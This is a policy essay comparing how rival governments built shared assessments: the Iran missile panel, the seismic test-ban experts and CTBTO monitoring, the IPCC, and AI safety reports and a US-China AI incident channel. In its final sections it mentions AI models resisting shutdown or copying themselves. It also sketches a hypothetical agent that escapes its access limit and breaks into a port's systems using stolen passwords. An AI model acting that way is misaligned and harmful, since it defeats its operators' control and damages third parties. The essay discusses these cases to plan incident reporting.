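The report's assumption of a 1,000-kilogram warhead also mattered a great deal. Vladimir Dvorkin, the retired Russian general who saw no danger in the 1995 rocket alarm, praised the report as the first of its kind. But his *Compromise in Threat Assessment* (Dvorkin, 2010) pointed to old Iraqi designs for a nuclear device weighing as little as 415 kilograms. The panel thought that the Shahab-3M, Iran's best liquid-fueled missile, could carry 1,000 kilograms a distance of 1,100 kilometers. Russian specialists had calculated 1,500 kilometers. Each kilogram removed from the load adds roughly a kilometer of range, so by the Russian figure, Iran's existing missile could carry a 500-kilogram warhead 2,000 kilometers. Dvorkin suspected that the two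 teams had compromised on the figures.

The panel's long-range estimate looks much better. By May 2025, both of its dates had passed, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency still counted no deployed Iranian intercontinental missile. The agency thought Iran could have a usable one by 2035 if it decided to build one, according to The Washington Times (2026). Some experts had expected faster progress than the panel did. In May 2010, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research group, forecast that a three-stage Sejjil with a range of 3,700 kilometers could be ready for deployment in as little as four or five years. Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Program* still puts the range of Iran's nuclear-capable missiles at about 2,000 kilometers.

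Even so, the panel cannot take full credit for this. RealClearWorld's *Sanctions Deal Strong Blow to Iran's Long-range Missile Development* (2012) argued that sanctions were cutting Iran off from propellant ingredients and parts for large solid-fuel motors. Iran may also have chosen not to build longer-range missiles, in which case a forecast that it would be unable to build them would look accurate whether or not it was.

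The nuclear estimates had no fixed dates because they started from an Iranian decision to build a bomb or, in *The debate over European missile defense* (Postol and Garwin, 2009), from the expulsion of inspectors. Neither was publicly known to have happened when the 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's enrichment for a few years. Iran has since evicted inspectors from everything except its power and research reactors, according to JINSA (2026), a pro-Israel policy group in Washington. But US and Israeli attacks between October 2024 and March 2026 damaged or destroyed Iran's main known enrichment and weapons sites, so nobody can now say how long building a bomb would have taken without the attacks.

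By late 2024 the six-year figure was out of date. Iran had so much enriched uranium that experts thought it could produce enough for one bomb in as little as 10 days. Building a warhead and fitting it to a missile would have taken several months to more than a year, according to USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*. The 2009 estimate was not necessarily wrong, because Iran had much further to go at the time, but it assumed that Iran had no secret enrichment plant. That assumption began to look doubtful in September 2009, when Western governments revealed that Iran was building one near Qom. US intelligence had known about the plant for some time, as Young notes in *The Reconfiguration of European Missile Defense, Russia's Response and the Likely Implications*, but the panel was working from open sources and could not have known this.

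### What the two governments accepted as evidence

Officials might do better because they have access to such intelligence. In July 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed that their experts would analyze missile threats together. *U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment Talks* (2010), a leaked U.S. State Department cable, is the American record of the second round of talks, held on December 22, 2009. Vann Van Diepen of the State Department led the American delegation, and Vladimir Nazarov of Russia's Security Council led the Russian one.

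Both sides had similar assessments of Iran's short-range missiles, which derive from the Soviet Scud. They agreed that Iran was developing a two-stage solid-fuel missile and trying to make more powerful liquid fuels. They also thought that Iran's Safir rocket had reached its limit in February 2009, when it put a satellite of less than 30 kilograms into orbit. Their views differed more on longer-range missiles.

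The two delegations had different standards of evidence. The Russians gave most weight to flight tests and photographs. The Americans also relied on computer models and on what Iran was trying to buy. They estimated that the modified Shahab-3 could carry 600 kilograms over 2,000 kilometers, partly because Iran had sought aluminum alloys that would make a lighter airframe. The Russians had seen flights of 1,700 kilometers at most and thought that even these required cutting the weight of the warhead section to about 250 kilograms. They disagreed that another 300 kilometers was a small step, because a missile might burn through or break up on a longer flight. Dvorkin's estimate for the same missile was closer to the American figure than to his own government's.

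The sharpest dispute was over the BM-25, a missile based on the Soviet R-27 that the Americans believed North Korea had sold to Iran. The Russians asked for photographs of it in Iran, and the Americans had none. The Americans said North Korea had paraded it in Pyongyang, but the Russians had watched the video and thought it showed a different missile. They called the BM-25 a myth and asked why Iran would buy an untested weapon. The Americans answered that Iran wanted to copy the engines, and that the small steering engines on the Safir's second stage looked like the R-27's. The unofficial panel had raised the same possibility about the Safir, though Dvorkin doubted it. North Korea successfully flew a missile of this type in 2016, so the weapon was real, but that does not prove North Korea sold any to Iran.

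They also disagreed about Iran's Sejjil missile. The Americans said they would not be surprised if Iran fielded a few within a year, while the Russians expected deployment to take five or six years. American estimates of the range of North Korea's Taepo Dong-2 rocket ran from 10,000 to 15,000 kilometers, and Russian estimates from 3,500 to 6,000. The Russians doubted that it could ever be a practical weapon, because it took so long to prepare for launch. The Americans replied that a desperate government would use what it had, perhaps by launching from a silo or striking first. By 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had up to ten intercontinental missiles. The Russians had acknowledged that North Korea could build such missiles after years of work, but they seem to have underestimated how determined it was to get them.

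### How much did secrecy matter?

Secrecy limited the exchange. The Russians showed slides on both countries' missiles but gave the Americans no paper copies. The Americans mostly cited internet photographs, press reports and information that governments had already shared within the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restricts missile exports. When the Russians asked for more information on the BM-25, the Americans promised to look for it before the next round. The cable does not show whether the Americans were withholding better evidence.

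The American and Russian delegations could not agree on what North Korea had launched in early July 2009. The Americans said the missiles included No Dongs, which can fly 1,000 kilometers or more. The Russians had no record of this and thought all the missiles had shorter ranges. Both governments had warning sensors, and a working data exchange that covered other countries' launches might have settled the question the same day.

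But many of the disagreements were about material both sides had seen, including the parade video and the photographs of the Safir. Van Diepen concluded that the two governments had "different perceptions" of the same data. More openness would have helped with the July launches, and perhaps with the BM-25, but it would not have settled how many test flights a missile needs before it counts as a weapon.

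Defining "threat" was also difficult. The Russians proposed that a missile threat exists only when a country has both the capability and the intention to attack. They offered a scale running from "challenge" through "danger" and "threat" to "strike", and they placed Iran at "challenge". Participants at the 2007 meeting in Moscow had set intentions aside because they could not agree on them, and this definition brought them back in. Coarse categories help in Crawford and Sobel's model, but here the choice of category would have decided much of the argument, because Russia held that only a threat could justify missile defenses. Van Diepen wanted to compare the assessments before working on the wording.

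Nazarov hoped to finish a joint document by the end of 2010 and keep it confidential. Neither government has published one, though the talks may have produced an agreed text that remains secret. The unofficial panel had no authority or secret intelligence, but it could publish its findings, and its members could compromise without committing their governments. A Russian official who accepted the American view of the BM-25 would have weakened Moscow's case against the missile shield.

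### A danger that neither state posed

American and Russian experts found it easier to agree on nuclear terrorism. In 2011 Harvard's Belfer Center and Moscow's Institute for US and Canadian Studies published *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Nuclear Terrorism*. Contributors included Matthew Bunn of Harvard, the former CIA officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen and two retired Russian generals, Viktor Yesin and Pavel Zolotarev. They agreed that the danger was urgent and that a skilled group could make a crude bomb if it obtained enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium. They also agreed that al-Qaeda, militants from the North Caucasus and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had all pursued nuclear weapons or materials. Their main recommendation was to guard nuclear materials better.

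Both countries had suffered major terrorist attacks, and neither had a disputed weapons program that depended on the answer. Agreement was also easier because the experts were not trying to predict when anything would happen, but this makes their judgment hard to evaluate. No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb since, which could mean that the experts overestimated the danger or that better security worked.

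However, a common enemy was not enough to get the subject onto the official agenda. At the December 2009 talks, the Russians raised the risk that extremists might obtain nuclear material in Pakistan, where by their count 120,000 to 130,000 people worked in or guarded the nuclear and missile programs. Van Diepen replied that this was more a nuclear matter than a missile one and would need a different channel. He may simply have been keeping the talks to their assigned topic, but the United States was also helping Pakistan protect those sites and had reason to be careful about what it told Russia.

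### Did agreement change policy?

On September 17, 2009, Obama canceled the Polish and Czech plan, as the panel had recommended four months earlier. The EastWest Institute, citing The Wall Street Journal, says its report played a role, and Holloway thought the decision and its framing were very close to the panel's conclusion. The panel had access to Jones, who had taken part in the 2007 meeting and had since become Obama's national security adviser. The EastWest Institute says that he and Russia's foreign minister received the main findings in February 2009.

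The administration gave other reasons. A National Intelligence Estimate from May 2009 had concluded that Iran would need three to five years longer than previously thought to build long-range missiles, according to Al Defaiya's *US sees delay in Iran long-range missile* (2009). The defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended the change. Young adds that the new plan promised earlier protection for US troops and cost less. It also focused on the shorter-range missiles that Iran already had. Obama would probably have made much the same decision without the panel, but its report may have made the change easier to defend, since he could point to independent scientists who had reached the same view.

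Any effect in Moscow is harder to see. The Russian government already opposed the shield, so the report did not require it to change its position, and Russian officials were still denying in December that Iran posed any missile threat. The panel may have had more influence on the decision to hold official talks. Dvorkin had little doubt that it did, though the two foreign ministers had discussed joint assessments before the report came out.

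### Did the panel choose people who already agreed?

Satellite Today pointed out that Coyle and Postol were well-known critics of American missile defense and that Russia strongly opposed the European system. A panel's joint rejection of a weapon is weak evidence against it if every member already opposed it before the first meeting. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the panel had relied on many inaccurate assumptions.

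The institute's president, John Edwin Mroz, wrote in the foreword that the experts had put politics aside. The institute replied more substantially by opening an online forum and posting a rebuttal by David Montague, Uzi Rubin and Dean Wilkening, with an answer from Holloway and Postol, according to Arms Control Wonk's *More Debate Re* (2009). Geoffrey Forden, who wrote that article, had commented on a draft of the technical sections as an outsider. The critics had commitments of their own, since Rubin had run Israel's missile-defense organization. They argued that Iran could build longer-range solid-fuel missiles that were not too cumbersome to move, and that export controls might come too late. The Arms Control Association's *Showcase of Missile Proliferation* later made the same case at length, noting that Iran was already opening factories for materials that the control regime was supposed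 to deny it.

The objection is strong on missile defense, where the American critics and the Russians agreed from the start. It is weaker on Iran's nuclear timetable, where the teams began with different views and spent months negotiating the text, so their agreement is more informative. On the missile estimates, its strength is somewhere in between. Both teams underrated solid fuel, and a panelist like Rubin would have objected before publication instead of afterward. Including him might have made the drafting take far longer than five months or fail altogether, but supporters of the missile shield would have found the result much harder to dismiss.

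## How have rival states built scientific assessments that both accept?

The Iran panel wrote a single report on one country, whereas seismologists from rival blocs have worked for decades on the narrower question of how to tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Their first agreement, in 1958, began to break down within five months. A later effort produced a data center in Vienna that serves the United States, Russia and China, probably in part because it leaves them to decide whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test.

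### The Geneva experts of 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from open-air nuclear tests had created strong pressure for a ban. The United States wanted a system for detecting violations before it signed anything, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower suggested that scientists work out the technical side. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that a ban was a political matter, but relented in May 1958. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Americans meant to use the talks to find out whether a treaty was feasible, while the Soviets thought the talks were a formality and a treaty was bound to follow.

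Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were harder, because a deeply buried bomb releases no debris and the only sign of it is the waves it sends through the earth. The experts had measurements from just one such explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

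They relied on a single clue to tell explosions from earthquakes, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. Seeing that first movement clearly takes many good stations.

The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts and thought existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, and both sides agreed to recommend it.

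Inspectors would have to examine the other 10% on site. The Soviets expected about 20 such cases a year and the Americans about 100. Western experts wanted every case to trigger an inspection. The Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member country. The conference ended without settling this.

### How new data reopened the agreement

In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. On January 5, 1959, the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the new measurements showed the agreed network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than five.

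James Fisk, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, told officials that the new measurements were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. But an American panel conceded in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* that the sample was still tiny.

The Soviets refused for months to discuss the data, then sent their seismologists to a second meeting in November 1959. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* traces the arguments through the verbatim records. Yevgeny Fedorov, the head of the Soviet delegation, treated the 1958 report as a binding legal text. He objected that the American seismographs did not exactly match the model it specified, although no existing instrument did.

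The two delegations also drew different conclusions from the same readings. Stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from an explosion tend to record weak signals, because a layer deep in the earth bends the waves away from them. The Soviets left these readings out, while the Americans included them in their average. The Americans arrived at *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* and the Soviets at *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*, where *M* is seismic magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and logarithms are to base 10.

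The gap matters, though it looks small, because weak earthquakes vastly outnumber strong ones. If a bomb of a given size makes a weaker signal, far more earthquakes resemble it. The last column shows seismologists' later findings, using figures from Richards and Zavales.

| | American reading, 1959 | Soviet reading, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.2 | 3.92 in Nevada, 4.45 in Kazakhstan |
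| Earthquakes a year at least that large | 25,000 | 3,000 | About 7,500 of magnitude 4 or more |

For Nevada, the correct answer was almost exactly halfway between the two sides' positions. In Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union later did much of its testing, explosions turned out to be easier to detect than even the Soviets had argued. The 1958 conference's estimate of 10,000 earthquakes a year was closer to the true number than either side's final figure in 1959.

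Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, made the most damaging error when he told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

The scientists seem to have believed what they argued, although Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no American instructions to stress disagreement and no sign that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a test ban, helped to present the theory that did the ban most harm, which held that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. So few explosions were on record that the data could be read in several ways, and each side probably settled its doubts according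 to what it feared more. The Americans feared undetected cheating, while the Soviets feared endless delay and inspectors who were really spies.

The second meeting produced a list of agreed improvements but no joint conclusions, and the Soviets, the British and the Americans issued separate statements. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

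Bad seismology was only part of the reason the two sides didn't agree to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963 Kennedy was still asking for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet soil, Khrushchev was offering two or three, and a full ban lacked enough support in Congress. But Richards and Zavales judge that the belief that monitoring was inadequate did a great deal to prevent a full ban. They also judge that monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s, though nobody ever built the Geneva network.

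An early agreement on a firm rule could also have gone badly. In February 1960 the Soviets proposed ruling out an inspection if a seismic event was more than 60 kilometers deep. In December 1961 the United States exploded a bomb about 350 meters underground in New Mexico. Its depth, as calculated from seismic data, was around 130 kilometers, so under the Soviet rule it would have passed as an earthquake.

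### The Group of Scientific Experts

Washington responded to the failure by paying for better seismology. According to Barth, the Defense Department raised government funding for the field more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. A new network of about 125 standard stations, most outside the United States, recorded earthquakes and explosions around the world. By the 1970s scientists had much less to disagree about.

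They still had no lasting place to work together. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) recalls that two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded after an expert meeting in Geneva in July 1973 that occasional meetings would lead nowhere. This led to the Group of Scientific Experts, of which Console was a member. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the group on July 22, 1976. Both superpowers took part, Swedes chaired it, and it lasted 20 years.

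The group had a more modest job than the experts of 1958. It had to specify a network of stations, the links for sending their data, and the centers that would process the data, but it did not have to say whether the result was good enough for a treaty. It could even postpone the question of how to tell a bomb from an earthquake, and Conference on Disarmament (1991) noted that the group had not yet addressed it after 15 years.

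The group still had political disagreements. In March 1986, some delegations insisted that its work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others said such matters lay outside its technical task. The group included both views in its report (Conference on Disarmament, 1986) and planned its next session.

It ran three large tests:

- In the first, from October to December 1984, stations sent only short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, over the network that weather services use.
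- In the second, from April to June 1991, 34 countries sent data from 60 stations for 42 days, this time including full recordings. Four centers, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, analyzed them in parallel.
- The third began in January 1995 with a single center in Arlington, Virginia. More than 50 countries took part, some by sending scientists to work there. By the second year the center was receiving data from 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations, according to the Conference on Disarmament.

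In the second test, the four centers worked from agreed procedures and compared their lists daily, but only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four. A Soviet and an American center could therefore disagree without anyone acting in bad faith, and in a crisis each government might have trusted its own center's list.

A single center removes that problem, but one mistake in its software reaches every country at once. The remedy was to give every country the underlying recordings as well as the results, so that any with competent seismologists could redo the analysis. This was especially important because the prototype center was a few miles from the Pentagon. The prototype ran until February 2000, and its software then moved to the permanent center in Vienna.

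### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The official group was still preparing its second test when private scientists began their own project. On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. They aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). By mid-July, researchers from the University of California, San Diego, had installed about a dozen instruments near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. These formed the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986).

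The project also aimed to improve estimates of the size of Soviet tests. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and Washington suspected Moscow of exceeding the limit. Rock in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves more efficiently than rock in Nevada. A legal 150-kiloton test at the Soviet site produces a magnitude of about 6.1, according to the formula seismologists later accepted for that site. The Nevada formula would have given an estimate of about 470 kilotons for the same signal.

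In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with showing that the accusations were mistaken and getting stalled negotiations moving. That may overstate the project's role, since relations between the superpowers were improving for many other reasons. The organizers openly wanted a test ban, so a skeptic could discount their conclusions more easily than the recordings. Because the agreement was private, Moscow could let in American instruments without conceding anything to Washington.

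### The data center's working rule

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted much of the group's design. The treaty has not entered into force, because several countries, including the United States and China, have signed but not ratified it. A preparatory organization, the CTBTO, runs the monitoring system anyway. Its data center began sending data to governments on February 21, 2000|

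.

CTBTO's *International Data Centre* describes how the work proceeds:

1. More than 300 facilities around the world send in data. Most record waves in the ground, the oceans or the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gas. Digital signatures make it possible to detect tampering on the way.
2. Computers in Vienna pick out the signals, work out which ones from different stations belong to the same event, and estimate its time, place, depth and magnitude. The method is the same whoever owns the territory.
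3. Automatic lists go to all member states about one, four and six hours after the event. Human analysts then check the results and issue a reviewed bulletin within two days. Members can also have all the raw data.
4. If radioactive gas or particles turn up days or weeks later, analysts use weather models to trace where they could have come from.
5. Each state decides for itself whether the event was a nuclear test.

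The center does narrow the field. It screens out events that look natural or like ordinary human activity. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect this to remove 32% of events, while 35% are too weak to consider, 19% lack enough data and 14% stay on the list. But staying on the list is not an accusation, and under the treaty the organization will not pass final judgment|

 on any event's origin.

This division of labor is probably the main reason rivals can tolerate the system. A government can accept a bulletin without accepting an accusation against itself or an ally, so it has less reason to dispute the seismology. In 1958 Western experts worried that a host country could reverse a station's readings by switching a few wires. Records of the same event from dozens of stations in other countries are a better safeguard against this than a digital signature, which would not catch the switch because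 it protects only what the instrument has already recorded.

The treaty also settles the old dispute over inspections, although the rules will apply only once it is in force. Under the text published by CTBTO (2023), at least 30 members of the organization's Executive Council must vote for an inspection within 96 hours of the request. A suspicious event does not trigger an inspection automatically, and no single country can veto one.

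### North Korea's test of September 3, 2017

North Korea's sixth and largest nuclear test is an example of the rule. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) reports that at 03:30 Universal Time, 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection, which gave a magnitude of 5.8. It also reports that member states had the data immediately and the first automatic analysis about an hour later.

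The reviewed bulletin followed on September 5. By then analysts had signals from 41 primary and 90 auxiliary seismic stations, two underwater stations and one that detects low-frequency sound in the air. They raised the magnitude to 6.1 and narrowed the location to 109 square kilometers around the known test site. They also found a second, much weaker event eight and a half minutes after the first, which was probably the collapse of the cavity the bomb had made.

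The organization described the main event as consistent with a man-made explosion. North Korea had announced the explosion, its largest, as a nuclear test, but the organization would not call it nuclear without radioactive traces, which its stations never found. In 2006, a station in northern Canada had detected radioactive xenon from a much smaller North Korean test within two weeks, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

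Countries and institutes made their own estimates of the size of North Korea's 2017 nuclear test. *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, used the formula magnitude = 0.75 log(yield) + *k*. No reliable yields were available for the North Korean site, so NORSAR used the value from a Russian Arctic site, *k* = 4.3, and got 250 kilotons. With the value for Kazakhstan, 4.45, the same magnitude gives about 160 kilotons. Other estimates ran from 120 to 160 kilotons, and the CTBTO took the unusual step of publishing its own range, 100 to 600 kilotons, according to KGOU (2017). The disagreement resembled the one in 1959, but governments could respond without resolving it.

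A harder case arose in February 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling it in roughly the way American physicists had described in 1959. China denied it. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. The shared data did not lead the two governments to agree, and very small explosions remain hard to identify. But other countries could examine the same recordings instead of relying on either government's word.

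### What line-by-line approval buys

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its member governments to agree on the findings themselves. Scientists write long chapters that review published research. Government delegates must then reach consensus on each sentence of a short summary for policymakers, while the scientists make sure that no change to it contradicts the chapters.

Governments find it awkward to dispute a sentence they have approved. In 2021 the members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, including major oil exporters, approved the statement that it is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the planet, which is a more definite commitment than governments make through any seismic bulletin.

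But agreement takes time and can weaken the wording. The panel's last full cycle of reports ran from 2015 to 2023. At a session in Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over the adjective for human influence on the climate before settling on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments cut figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary, though the full report kept them. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates rejected text that conflicted with their negotiating positions.

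Giving every government a say over every line of a report does not ensure that they all endorse it, and the process is most valuable while the important governments take part. In 2018 the United States joined the consensus on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's report about 1.5 degrees of warming, but stated that this did not mean it endorsed the findings. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the panel.

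### Two assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, two shorter updates that autumn, and a second full report in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each full report. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of an advisory panel for the first full report, as did the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

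The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Governments don't have to approve the text, so they can't delete sentences from it. For the same reason, a government's support commits it to little and is easy to withdraw. China was among the backers of the second report, but Bengio confirmed to TIME that the United States declined to back it.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favor and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel still includes two Americans and two Chinese, because members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. It is meant to summarize the evidence each year without recommending policies, and its first report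 was due in time for a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July 2026.

Both bodies resemble the part of the climate panel that writes the chapters, but without the line-by-line approval. They have little in common with the data center in Vienna because they have no monitoring stations. A seismometer in Kazakhstan records an explosion in western China without Beijing's consent, but no comparable instrument records what an unreleased AI model did inside a company's laboratory. The experts therefore depend largely on what companies and outside researchers choose to publish.

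These assessments are also slow compared with the technology. The text of the January 2025 report was finished on December 5, 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note about them before publication. The shorter updates were meant to close such gaps, but they still take months. The first list from Vienna takes about an hour, which would also be too slow for missile warning because a missile fired between Russia and the United States lands in half that time.

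An annual assessment can still help governments prepare for early warnings. If American and Chinese experts have already agreed on what a dangerous loss of control over an AI system would look like, officials will have less to argue about when one occurs. Someone would still have to report the incident on the day it happened, and the people most likely to know about it currently work for the company involved.

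## Is the planned US–China channel for AI incidents an early-warning system?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. As the two governments have described it so far, the channel will carry messages from people who already know about a problem, but will not detect problems itself. It is therefore more like the notification link between Washington and Moscow than a warning satellite. It could still give early warning if one country noticed a dangerous failure and told the other before the damage spread there.

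### Talks before September 2026

The Biden administration held the first official AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the meeting's lack of progress on the makeup of the delegations and advise both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. There were no further official AI talks for more than two years, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls remarkable. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue.

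Unofficial talks continued in the meantime. Two weeks before the Beijing summit, three American researchers went to China to discuss loss of control, meaning AI systems that their operators can no longer direct or stop. They describe the trip in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026). Before the agreement, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) had proposed a hotline modeled on the US–Soviet line of 1963.

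### What the two governments agreed

In talks with Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately accept. The proposal came up during trade consultations, so the people who negotiated the channel may not be the ones who will run it.

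Both governments announced the agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House late on September 25 and the Chinese side on September 26. The two texts, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, and both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese government refers to AI, and it promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government promised it "in" November.

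"Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "AI". Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a literal reader could argue that the American text doesn't cover an accident with an ordinary model. Neither government seems to mean that, but they will need a common definition before they can list reportable incidents.

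The two governments also plan a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They have not explained which channel they would use for an incident involving a military AI system.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

China's negotiators left the details for later. One of them told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the account listed what they still had to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. On October 8, a reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman referred the question to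 the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site.

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech on November 10. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, which was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

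Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour, amid new friction over American limits on AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In an interview the next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it is unclear how much further, because he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others of "major" actions and operations (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

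It is unconfirmed whether the AI dialogue held a separate session in November. On November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the session as set for that month. Neither government is known to have published any results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent has spoken of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models, but the two governments have not defined "serious" or "prompt". They also have not announced who will staff the line, how soon a reply is due, or what happens after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out a week after the speech.

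### Why a missile launch is easier to report

Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, writes in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that sensors can detect a missile, but an algorithm has no comparable signature. The same AI model can also have civilian and military uses, which makes it harder to tell what an incident means.

| | Missile launch | AI incident |
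|---|---|---|
| What happened | A rocket left the ground or the sea | No agreed definition |
| Who can notice first | Often the rival, by satellite | Usually the developer, the operator or the victim |
| Where it began | A point on a map | Perhaps rented computers in several countries |
| Who is responsible | Usually the state that controls the launcher | The developer, the user and the computers' owner may be in different countries |
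| When it is over | In about half an hour for a missile between Russia and the United States | Possibly never certain, because copies may survive |
| What the other side can check | The flight path | The effects on its own computers |

A message about an AI incident, unlike a launch notice, may be the only information the other government gets, and that government will often be unable to check it independently.

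The two governments could define a reportable incident by the damage done, such as deaths or the failure of a power grid. Damage is fairly easy to verify, but a warning sent after it occurs is too late for the first victims. They could also define an incident by what a model does, such as copying itself to outside computers or preventing its operators from shutting it down. That would produce earlier warnings, but the developer might be the only one who knew that a report was due. A broad definition would also produce many reports of minor failures in company tests, and officials might stop reading them carefully.

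A model's nationality also complicates reporting. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, so the Chinese government might know nothing about it if criminals in a third country used one to shut down an American hospital. Bessent's phrase about a country's own models leaves unclear whether Beijing would be expected to send a message in that case.

### A hypothetical incident at a port

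Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on computers by itself. The agent gets around a limit on its internet access and uses stolen passwords to enter a Chinese port's scheduling system, where its changes stop the cranes.

In the first hour, the port's engineers know that the cranes have stopped. They can trace the logins to a rented server in Singapore, but they can't see who is using it. The company may not have noticed anything yet, in which case Washington has nothing to send. The most useful message then would be a question from Beijing, but a channel designed only for admitting responsibility would not allow one.

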